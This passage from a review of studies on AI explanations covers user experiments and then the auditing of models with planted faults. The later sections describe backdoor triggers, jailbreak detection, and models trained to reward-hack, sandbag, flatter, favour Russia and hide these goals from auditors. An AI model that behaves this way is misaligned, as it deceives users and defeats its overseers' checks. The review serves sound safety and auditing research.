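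In the melanoma experiment, by contrast, clinicians with more experience of examining magnified skin images tended to gain more from the explanations. The group whose accuracy fell most said they rarely examined such images. The correlation between experience and gain was weak (0.2, 95% interval 0.02 to 0.37), but it makes sense if judging the explanation requires the same skill as making the diagnosis.

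*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a 2026 experiment, provides more direct evidence on checking. Participants decided whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, and the study links verifiable explanations to closer checking of the image itself. The AI was wrong about the same six of the 24 X-rays for every participant, so the effect of its mistakes can't be separated from anything unusual about those images. The researchers also caution that the result may not hold for non-visual data or for evidence that people can't look at again, and both cautions would apply to a fraud score.

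If the heat map helps by pointing workers to the right place, it is debatable whether it works as an explanation. Senoner and colleagues argue that it contains no more information from the AI's perspective, since the score is identical in both groups. But the heat map also shows the worker where the suspected fault is, which the score does not. A plain arrow might help just as much without showing how the model arrived at its score. An experiment could test this by giving one group arrows and another heat maps. The distinction hardly matters for Siemens, because workers would find more defects with either, but it matters a great deal to anyone who cites the result as evidence that explaining a model's reasoning helps people in general.

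### When the decision depends on the reason

An earlier factory study, *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022), used explanations for a different purpose, to find out why a semiconductor plant was producing faulty chips. A model learned to predict quality from a large set of production parameters, and SHAP then showed how each parameter was related to the predictions. These results guided the choice of which production steps to change.

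A prediction alone would be almost useless to an engineer in a chip factory, who could learn that the next batch will probably contain many faulty chips and still not know which machine to adjust. A fraud analyst, by contrast, can act on a score without knowing the reasons behind it, because the analyst only has to decide whether to approve or reject the payment.

The abstract of *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* reports that an experiment at the plant reduced yield loss, the share of production that fails, by 21.7% compared with the average in the data. If the plant normally lost 10% of its chips, it would now lose about 7.8%. Yield also improved significantly when the company later introduced the decision model more widely. The ETH Board's *Improving quality through artificial intelligence* reports over 50% fewer defective products in one experiment.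 The 21.7% figure is safer to quote because it comes from the researchers' own summary, which gives the baseline.

A large SHAP value shows that the model relies on a parameter, but that parameter may only be correlated with the real cause of the faults. The researchers addressed this common worry by changing the process and measuring the yield, so they tested whether acting on the explanation worked and did not have to ask anyone whether it seemed right. Lundberg and colleagues could have tested Prescience similarly, by checking whether anaesthetists who saw the reasons chose better adjustments.

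But a comparison with average yield measures the benefit of the whole project, including the attention engineers gave to the problem. The paper argues that traditional methods can miss important causes of faults, which is a reason to expect SHAP to do better. A more informative comparison would give two teams of engineers the same production data and budget for changes. One team would use SHAP to choose changes and the other would use the plant's usual statistics. The difference in yield would show how much the explanations added.

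## People checking the answers of language models

A factory worker can check a heat map by looking at the circuit board, but someone who asks a language model a factual question often has no evidence available except the model's written explanation. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, generate both the answer and the explanation one word or part of a word at a time, using patterns in the text they learned from.

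A feature attribution has a fixed relation to the model's output. For the headphones payment, the SHAP contributions must add up to the score of 560. A language model's explanation has no such constraint. It might give the mismatched addresses as the reason even if they didn't affect the answer. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, therefore treat such rationales as plausible text and not as insight into how the model works.

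Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, make a similar distinction between why an answer is correct and why the model gave it. For their study materials, they asked ChatGPT why the right answer to a question was correct, then why the wrong answer was correct, and got a fluent paragraph each time, which shows how loosely the two can be connected.

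Such text can still be useful. Someone who asks a model how many moons Neptune has needs some way to tell whether its answer of 14 is right, but doesn't need to know how the model arrived at it.

A language model can also put another method's output into words. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* describes an experiment by Martens and colleagues (2025), who turned SHAP values into short narratives. Users found the narratives more convincing than the raw values in 93% of cases and understood the model's reasoning much better, but the narratives did not change how often users agreed with the model's decisions.

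### ChatGPT against Wikipedia passages

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's explanations with the passages that a search engine might return. Eighty people recruited online each judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a collection that people had written to be hard to verify. One was "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons."

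The study had five groups of 16 people, and each group saw different evidence. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote its explanations from the same ten Wikipedia paragraphs that some participants read. Its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

| Information shown | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
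| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall accuracy was 74% with the explanation, 73% with the passages and 59% with only the claim. Participants needed one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. Readers of the explanations spent about as long on the wrong ones as on the right ones, which suggests that they seldom noticed a problem.

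No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without its explanation, so the rise from 59% to 74% combines the effects of both, as in the experiment with five anaesthetists. Participants could have reached about 78% by copying every verdict.

### Arguments for both sides

Si and colleagues tried to reduce over-reliance by having ChatGPT argue both that a claim was true and that it was false. Compared with a single explanation, this raised people's accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when the verdict was right. If the model is right 78% of the time, overall accuracy falls by about six points (0.78 × 14 − 0.22 × 21). The two effects would cancel out if it were right 60% of the time. Showing both sides becomes less attractive as the model gets more accurate, unless accepting a wrong verdict does much more damage than rejecting a right one.

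Participants usually chose the side that seemed more convincing, which is risky when a model can invent evidence. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in all-time wins. He ranks fifth, but ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated the false ranking and attributed it to Wikipedia. In other cases, both arguments reached the same conclusion even though ChatGPT had been told to argue opposite sides, and participants reasonably took this agreement as a clue to the right answer.

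People shown both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim. Si and colleagues conclude that showing both has no benefit over showing the passages alone. That is a little strong, because the figures in the table imply that accuracy was about four points higher overall with both. With 16 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of that size. When ChatGPT was wrong, people did worse with both than with the passages alone, though this difference is uncertain too.

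### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional system. They prepared Theta's responses in 2024 using GPT-4o and made half of its answers wrong. Each answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both an explanation and sources. Si and colleagues did not test answers alone. Including them lets Kim and colleagues isolate the effect of an explanation.

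| Theta's response | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong | Time when right | Time when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 63 s | 53 s |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 65 s | 63 s |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 74 s | 83 s |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 78 s | 86 s |

Without sources, the explanation added 11 points when Theta was right and subtracted almost five when it was wrong. Participants thought the explanations justified wrong and right answers about equally well, with average ratings of 5.51 and 5.52 out of 7. They also became more confident and had fewer follow-up questions, whether or not Theta was right.

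Accuracy in the wrong-answer column is low partly because Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people in a pilot test had got wrong, so Theta's mistakes often matched what participants would have guessed on their own.

Adding sources to a bare answer improved participants' accuracy by six percentage points when Theta was right and by ten when it was wrong. Participants also took 11 seconds longer on right answers and 30 seconds longer on wrong ones. Adding an explanation as well removed most of the gain on wrong answers, where accuracy fell from 32% to 23%, but raised accuracy on right answers from 73% to 80%.

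Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people were correct 37% of the time if they had clicked and 24% if they had not. Since they chose whether to click, part of this difference may come from more careful people clicking more often. Even those who clicked failed to correct almost two-thirds of Theta's wrong answers, although the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate.

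Contradictions in explanations also helped participants reject wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the model answered "yes" to whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. In Si and colleagues' study, contradictions were also participants' most common reason for overruling a wrong explanation.

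Kim and colleagues suggest that designers highlight contradictions. The contradictions in their experiment arose by accident on three questions, and those questions may also have been easier to get right. None of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment didn't measure how many correct answers people would reject if a tool flagged contradictions in the explanations for them too.

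Questioning the model further rarely changed people's answers in a smaller study by the same group. Sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with suggested prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases.

### Longer explanations and higher confidence

If the explanation itself makes people trust an answer, a longer explanation might make them trust it more. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people. Each participant read responses to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each response was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

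Steyvers and colleagues first measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. They used the AUC, the same score used for the anaesthetists' forecasts, where guessing gives 0.5. With ordinary explanations, participants scored about 0.6. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore contained useful information about their likely mistakes that was missing from the explanations.

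A second experiment varied the length of the response and the certainty of its wording. The shortest version had about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. People were more confident in the answers when the responses were longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word statements.

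Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, for example "I am not sure" when the probability was low. Participants judged the model's reliability better in these cases, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants had no specialist knowledge. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants were right 33% of the time when they overruled the model, and the model was right on 39% of those questions.

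Participants could not look up the answer or pass the case to a colleague. An answer of "I am not sure" may be more useful to someone who can, such as a fraud analyst.

### Evaluators screening real proposals

These experiments used general knowledge questions and people recruited online or through a screening survey. The field experiment in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) is closer to an application-grounded evaluation. It used GPT-4 and proposals from a 2024 competition, although it became news in September 2026, when Wright (2026) reported it in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*.

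MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose, ran the competition. The researchers asked 72 experts and 156 community screeners to decide which of 48 health proposals should go to the next round. Screeners worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. They made 3,002 decisions.

According to the 2025 paper, screeners did better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the recommendations included a rationale. Adding the rationale made screeners follow the recommendations more often but did not improve the quality of their decisions. An earlier analysis in *The Narrative AI Advantage* found that, for criteria that call for personal judgment, screeners followed recommendations 12 percentage points more often when given a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference for factual criteria. Experts and non-experts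 responded similarly.

This fits the account of checking in the previous section. Screeners can check a factual criticism against the proposal, but a criticism of its originality is harder to check, so a well-written argument has more influence. Mouse-tracking data also showed that screeners who clicked more on factual grounds for rejection were more likely to overrule them, although they may have clicked more because they already had doubts.

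Wright quotes a newer version of the research, in which explanations led screeners to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. In this version, only recommendations without a rationale improved decisions, whereas the 2025 abstract reports an improvement with or without one. In both versions, adding a rationale increased compliance but did not lead to better decisions. The panel's opinion is also an imperfect standard, since nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded.

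### Persuasive and neutral explanations

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tests the same question in a controlled experiment. Its 320 participants predicted whether people earned more than a given income or whether students would pass a course. They saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. Unlike Kim and colleagues' participants, they learned after every decision whether they had been right.

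Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction (p = 0.03). The extremely persuasive explanations had no such effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. They also slowed people's decisions.

In an exploratory analysis, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* found that explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so if agreement rose by one percentage point for both kinds of prediction, accuracy would rise by only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, too little for this experiment to detect. The lack of a clear gain in accuracy is consistent with a small average benefit, but not with explanations making people much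 better at spotting errors.

Other work from 2026 does not settle whether people do better with an explanation than with a prediction alone. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* tested 166 people on fake online reviews, but compared written explanations only with highlighted words. *Quality Without Usefulness* found that high-quality explanations did not reliably help with five tasks, but it used language models as judges instead of people.

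### What newer models might change

Developers have since replaced GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and none of these experiments repeats the comparison between answers with and without explanations using a later model. The persuasion paper does include explanations generated by newer models. It predicts similar results because the text was similar, but participants did not see these explanations.

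Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with one of several more recent models, which argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and participants trusted AI more after a model had argued for the conspiracy. Newer models can therefore be persuasive when wrong, but the researchers had instructed these models to persuade. An explanation of an unintended error might have less effect.

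Newer models may also make fewer mistakes, which would make trusting them helpful more often and harmful less often. The table below applies the accuracy rates from Kim and colleagues' experiment to a model that is right 95% of the time, assuming people would treat its right and wrong answers as they treated Theta's.

| Response | Accuracy if the model is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 95% of the time |
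|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 44.5% | 64.9% |
| Answer and explanation | 47.7% | 75.2% |
| Answer and sources | 52.6% | 71.3% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 51.5% | 77.1% |
| Accepting every answer | 50.0% | 95.0% |

With the more accurate model, explanations would raise people's accuracy by ten points, even though people would be worse at catching its mistakes. Sources alone would then help less than explanations alone, because the extra errors that sources help people catch would be rare. An experiment with a newer model could therefore find that explanations help a lot on average, but entirely because people accept more answers, as happened with the radiologists.

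## Developers and auditors looking for planted faults

Developers and auditors have to judge the model itself, whereas the people in the experiments so far used a model's output to decide something else, such as whether to approve a payment. A model's predictions may not be enough to judge it by, because it can give right answers for bad reasons. One model for detecting hip fractures, for example, relied on the type of scanner that took the X-ray. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 53% said they had used explanations to debug models.

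In one encouraging early demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. But we can't tell from a striking example how often a developer who hadn't already thought of snow would notice the problem.

### How a planted-fault experiment works

To find out, researchers give a model a fault on purpose and ask other people to find it.

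1. The researchers train a model with a known fault. In the merchant's fraud model, they could label every training payment of exactly $99 as legitimate, so that the model learns to approve such payments.
2. They check that the fault took hold. They might change the amount on other payments to $99 and count how many the model now approves.
3. They hand the model to investigators without telling them what the fault is.
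4. Some investigators also get an explanation tool, such as SHAP. The others can only look at the model's predictions.
5. The researchers compare how often each group finds the fault.

If 60% of investigators with SHAP find the $99 rule and 45% of those without SHAP do, SHAP raises the discovery rate by 15 percentage points.

Planting a fault gives researchers a ground truth that ordinary user studies lack. In the merchant's experiments, the researchers knew which payments were fraudulent but had no independent record of what the model had learned, so they could grade an analyst's decisions but not the analyst's understanding of the model. When researchers plant a fault, they know at least one thing the model has learned and can check an investigator's account of it. They also know there is a fault to find, whereas a team that finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether it missed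 a fault or there was none.

### Heat maps of faulty image classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of fault in image classifiers. For one, they trained a model to distinguish birds from dogs using images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The model learned the backgrounds so well that it classified pictures of the sky or forest alone with 97% accuracy.

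Fifteen attribution methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, put weight on the background. Their heat maps closely resembled the one the researchers expected from a model with this fault. Similarity scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical.

Other faults did not show up in the heat maps. When the researchers mislabeled a tenth of the training images, the heat maps for those images looked much the same as with correct labels. Some methods also produced nearly the same heat map after the researchers reset the network's upper layers to random values, which destroys much of what the model has learned.

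Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw images of dogs with the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale. Each column of the table gives the median rating with one of three attribution methods.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
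|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Learned the backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers rejected the model with wrong labels mainly because they saw that its predictions were wrong. With the background fault, most of them noticed that the heat map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models using attributions. This seems too strong for the background fault, where the median rating fell by two points with two of the three methods. But every tester saw heat maps, so the study can't show what the ratings would have been without them.

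### When the developer doesn't know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added the missing comparison in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. The researchers planted one by adding a hospital's tag to every hand X-ray from children who had not reached puberty, so that a model for estimating bone age could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. They also planted a striped pattern and a blurred background.

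They measured each fault by adding the signal to images that the model had put in other classes and counting how often the model switched to the class associated with the signal. They called a model faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

When an image contained the tag, heat maps highlighted it if the model relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it if the model ignored it. A developer who suspected the tag could therefore wrongly conclude that a sound model relied on it. If none of the developer's images contained the tag, the heat maps gave little sign of a problem. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

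In the accompanying user study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw the predictions alone or with an explanation from one of three methods. SmoothGrad produces heat maps. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. Influence functions rank the training images by how much they affected the prediction.

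| Shown with the predictions | Normal model, unwarned | Faulty model, unwarned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective for unwarned participants, because no unwarned group clearly rejected the faulty model. Among the warned groups, only the one given TCAV explanations clearly rejected it.

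The medians suggest that the explanations had some effect on unwarned participants too. People who saw only predictions gave both the faulty and the normal model a median rating of 4. With any of the three explanations, the faulty model's median was 3, and the paper marks all three results as statistically significant. Influence functions also lowered the normal model's rating, so they seem to have made people more doubtful in general. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered only the faulty model's median. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided developer might still release the model.

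*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a more optimistic reply, proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the spurious signal is unknown, and argues in its subtitle that some may be effective. Even if an explanation contains signs of an unknown fault, a developer still has to notice and interpret them.

### Forks, cicadas and hidden triggers

A heat map can only explain the model's response to an image the developer already has. If the model fails only on images that contain a fork, and no test image contains one, no heat map will reveal the problem. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore tested tools that create new images to provoke a given output.

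The researchers planted 12 triggers in a classifier that sorts images into 1,000 classes. Four were small pictures pasted onto an image, such as a smiley face that made the model answer "bullfrog". Four more were visual styles, such as wood grain, applied to the whole image. The other four were ordinary objects already in the photograph, such as a fork that made the model answer "cicada". The pasted pictures and styles worked between 82% and 100% of the time, and the ordinary objects between 31% and 43%. On images without triggers, the model's accuracy fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so someone testing it on such images would see little sign of a fault.

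Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a pasted trigger, which gave the methods an unrealistic advantage. Most were little or no better at locating the trigger than an edge detector, which marks the outlines in an image and uses no information about the model.

They then tested nine tools for creating images, including two of their own. For the output "cicada", a good tool should produce an image that looks like a fork. The researchers divided 1,000 people into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw one tool's images, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. Everyone tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

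With the best tools, people identified the triggers more often than they would have by guessing, but no tool helped them do so more than 50% of the time. People did best with all nine tools together, though not significantly better than with the best single tool. No tool successfully revealed the visual styles.

The multiple-choice format made the task easier than real debugging. Someone who sees a blurry shape with prongs may pick "fork" from a list of eight even if they would not have thought of it unprompted. But the task was also harder in one way, because participants could not test their guesses. A developer who suspected forks could paste one into other photographs and see whether the model labelled them "cicada".

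### What a sparse autoencoder does

Language models are harder to investigate because the possible faults include anything a model might say. Many researchers have looked for help inside the model. As a language model processes each piece of text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, but a person can't learn much by reading them directly.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few meaningful parts:

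x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations and b is a constant. Each d is a fixed pattern that the autoencoder has learned, and each f is the strength of that pattern in the current text. Researchers call these parts latents. An autoencoder may have a great many latents (131,000 in some of Google DeepMind's), but training penalises it for using many at once and for reconstructing x inaccurately. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one concept. Researchers label a latent by reading the passages in which it is strongest, which might all contain question marks or discuss AI regulation.

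Nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses, so it is hard to check whether these are the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the same idea as planted faults by testing autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features. The same autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, so an accurate reconstruction does not show that the latents match the real features.

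### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful requests to a chat model. Some requests were disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts also contained harmful text but asked, for example, only how many words it had.

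Their baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations with weights learned from labelled examples. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks absent from training. They had expected detectors built from a few latents to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a linear probe can more easily fit accidental patterns.

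The linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 is perfect. Detectors based on a single latent did much worse. Detectors that combined about 20 latents were almost perfect on prompts like those in training, but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoder also seems to lose information. On familiar prompts, a linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the originals, but on unfamiliar prompts it scored 0.048 lower.

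Smith and colleagues found sparse autoencoders useful for debugging their data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts appeared to respond to question marks. The researchers noticed that only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have scored well just by looking for question marks. They removed this and other accidental differences before the main comparison, a change that also helped the linear probe. They doubt they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, unless they had inspected the data by hand.

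Here a tool helped its users find a natural fault, which is rare in this literature. But Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods for finding spurious correlations and detecting poor data. In a blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that sparse autoencoders repeatedly looked promising in their own research until they tried hard to find a strong baseline, and then the advantage disappeared.

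### Disagreement over the negative results

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model's output towards a concept. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning, which means training the model further on examples. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

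In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut the original comparison. They found that sparse autoencoders came close to a standard finetuning method on the same benchmark when a supervised procedure selected and labelled the latents. The original comparison may therefore have underrated the latents because they were badly chosen or labelled. However, the supervised procedure requires knowing the concept in advance, so an auditor looking for an unknown fault can't use it.

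Google DeepMind's team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, citing its own results, those of other groups and technical problems with the method. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, thinks the harmful-request experiment is a poor test of how well autoencoders break activations down into human concepts. Even an autoencoder that did this perfectly might not produce better detectors, he argues, because there was never a strong reason to think that a detector using few concepts would cope better with unfamiliar prompts. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it still counts against sparse autoencoders if linear probes can do it and autoencoders can't.

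Both arguments have some merit. The experiment is good evidence about which detector to install, but weaker evidence about whether latents help people find faults, because nobody used them to investigate anything. The episode with the question marks was closer to an investigation, and the latents helped.

### Teams of human auditors

In an auditing game, researchers train a language model to have a hidden fault and challenge teams of people to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 game, which Marks led, the model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how developers score its answers, known as reward hacking. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

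This shows that people can uncover a concealed objective in a language model. It is weaker evidence of how much any one tool contributed, since four teams are too few to compare tools. Marks later wrote that semantic search was a good baseline in the game. Semantic search finds text by meaning instead of exact wording, and can be used on training data without access to a model's internals. He took its success as a sign that interpretability methods beat the alternatives on fewer tasks than he had thought.

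Sheshadri and colleagues describe another game, in which auditors who could only send prompts and read answers were unable to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. Access to more than a model's answers may therefore matter for finding some faults.

Games with human auditors are also hard to repeat, because skilled auditors have little time and can't play the same game again with a different tool once they know the answer.

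### AuditBench's 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. One version flatters the user, another quietly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another presents fake solutions to impossible programming problems.

The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 made-up documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. One trained them on evasive replies. The other also penalised confessions, which made the models harder to audit. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

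The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and usually had one additional tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and a language model checked whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, or 896 times per tool.

Three of the tools made the model produce text in unusual ways. With text completion, the model continues a document instead of answering a question. With user sampling, it writes the user's next message. Prefilling supplies the opening words of its answer. In the "automated" versions, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the tool so that the agent did not have to.

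| Tools available to the agent | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

The top three tools only elicit more varied output from the model and don't explain its internals. Without automation, they were no better than chat alone.

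The five tools that used the model's internals were less successful. They were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they would predict, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in plain English. The easiest models to audit had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those, the tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. On similar models that had learned from conversations, they made almost no difference. On the models with the stronger training, the agent did almost four percentage points worse with the tools than with chat alone.

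Activation oracles and one kind of steering were the most useful of the five. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens provided little benefit on any type of model. Honesty steering, which alters the activations to make answers more honest, was clearly harmful because it often led models to report faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

Some successes don't show up in the averages. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In the version that was easiest to audit, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose latents pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with automated text completion and prefilling.

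### Why good evidence didn't always help

Some tools performed well when the researchers checked their output for relevant evidence, but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often neglected the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered ordinary text completion, the agent never used it. Some tools also distracted the agent from a better approach. When given summaries from Petri, the agent questioned the model only about a third as often as without them, and it missed behaviours it would normally have found.

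The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. On the model that faked solutions to programming problems, the sparse autoencoder identified latents about the input and output format of competitive programming problems. Despite this strong hint, the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The same thing happened in the experiments with people. Testers in the 2020 study noticed that the heat map highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some still recommended the model. Checking a tool's output for relevant evidence is a proxy task and has the same weakness as forward simulation.

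Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. A human auditor might also have understood the hint about programming problems. AuditBench measures how well one agent uses each tool. Using agents in place of people raises other questions, which a later section discusses.

The scoring is lenient in two ways. The agent needs only one correct guess out of ten, whereas a company would have to investigate all ten. Every model also has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to report a fault in a sound model. Honesty steering shows that this can happen. The 2022 study of spurious correlations was better in this respect because it included normal models.

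### How planted faults differ from natural ones

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that planting their triggers tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the model's response. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly warn that the extra training used to plant a behaviour changes a small and readable part of the model, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out.

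AuditBench contains some evidence that tools pick up traces of how a fault was planted. Automated text completion, which makes a model continue a document, found the planted behaviour in over 80% of runs on models that had learned it from documents. It may partly have been recovering the training material, since its advantage was much smaller on models that had learned from conversations. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When user sampling had it write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, like those in its training conversations. A fault that arose naturally might not come from such a uniform set of examples.

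If planted faults are easier to find than accidental ones, failures to find them are more worrying, because a tool that can't reveal a strong, deliberate fault seems unlikely to reveal a weak, accidental one. On the hardest models in AuditBench, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, nine of the 12 additional tools lowered the agent's success rate compared with chat alone, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

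But planted faults can also be stranger than natural ones, which may make them harder to find. Few people would think to check whether a model labels pictures of forks as cicadas. A hospital's developers might well suspect that a model had learned to recognise a scanner or a tag, and the 2022 study found that explanations work better when people know what to look for. For this reason, Casper and colleagues doubt that failure on their benchmark is strong evidence against a tool. AuditBench's models were also trained to conceal their faults, unlike a medical classifier that learned a shortcut by accident.

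Varying how the faults are planted helps with this problem. If Sheshadri and colleagues had used only documents and the weaker training, they could have concluded that tools for reading a model's internals generally help. Researchers could also test tools on old versions of real models whose faults were discovered only after release. Investigators who had not heard about the fault would search for it with and without a tool. Fewer faults would be available, but they would have arisen naturally, and researchers would already know what they were.

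### Research on internals as science

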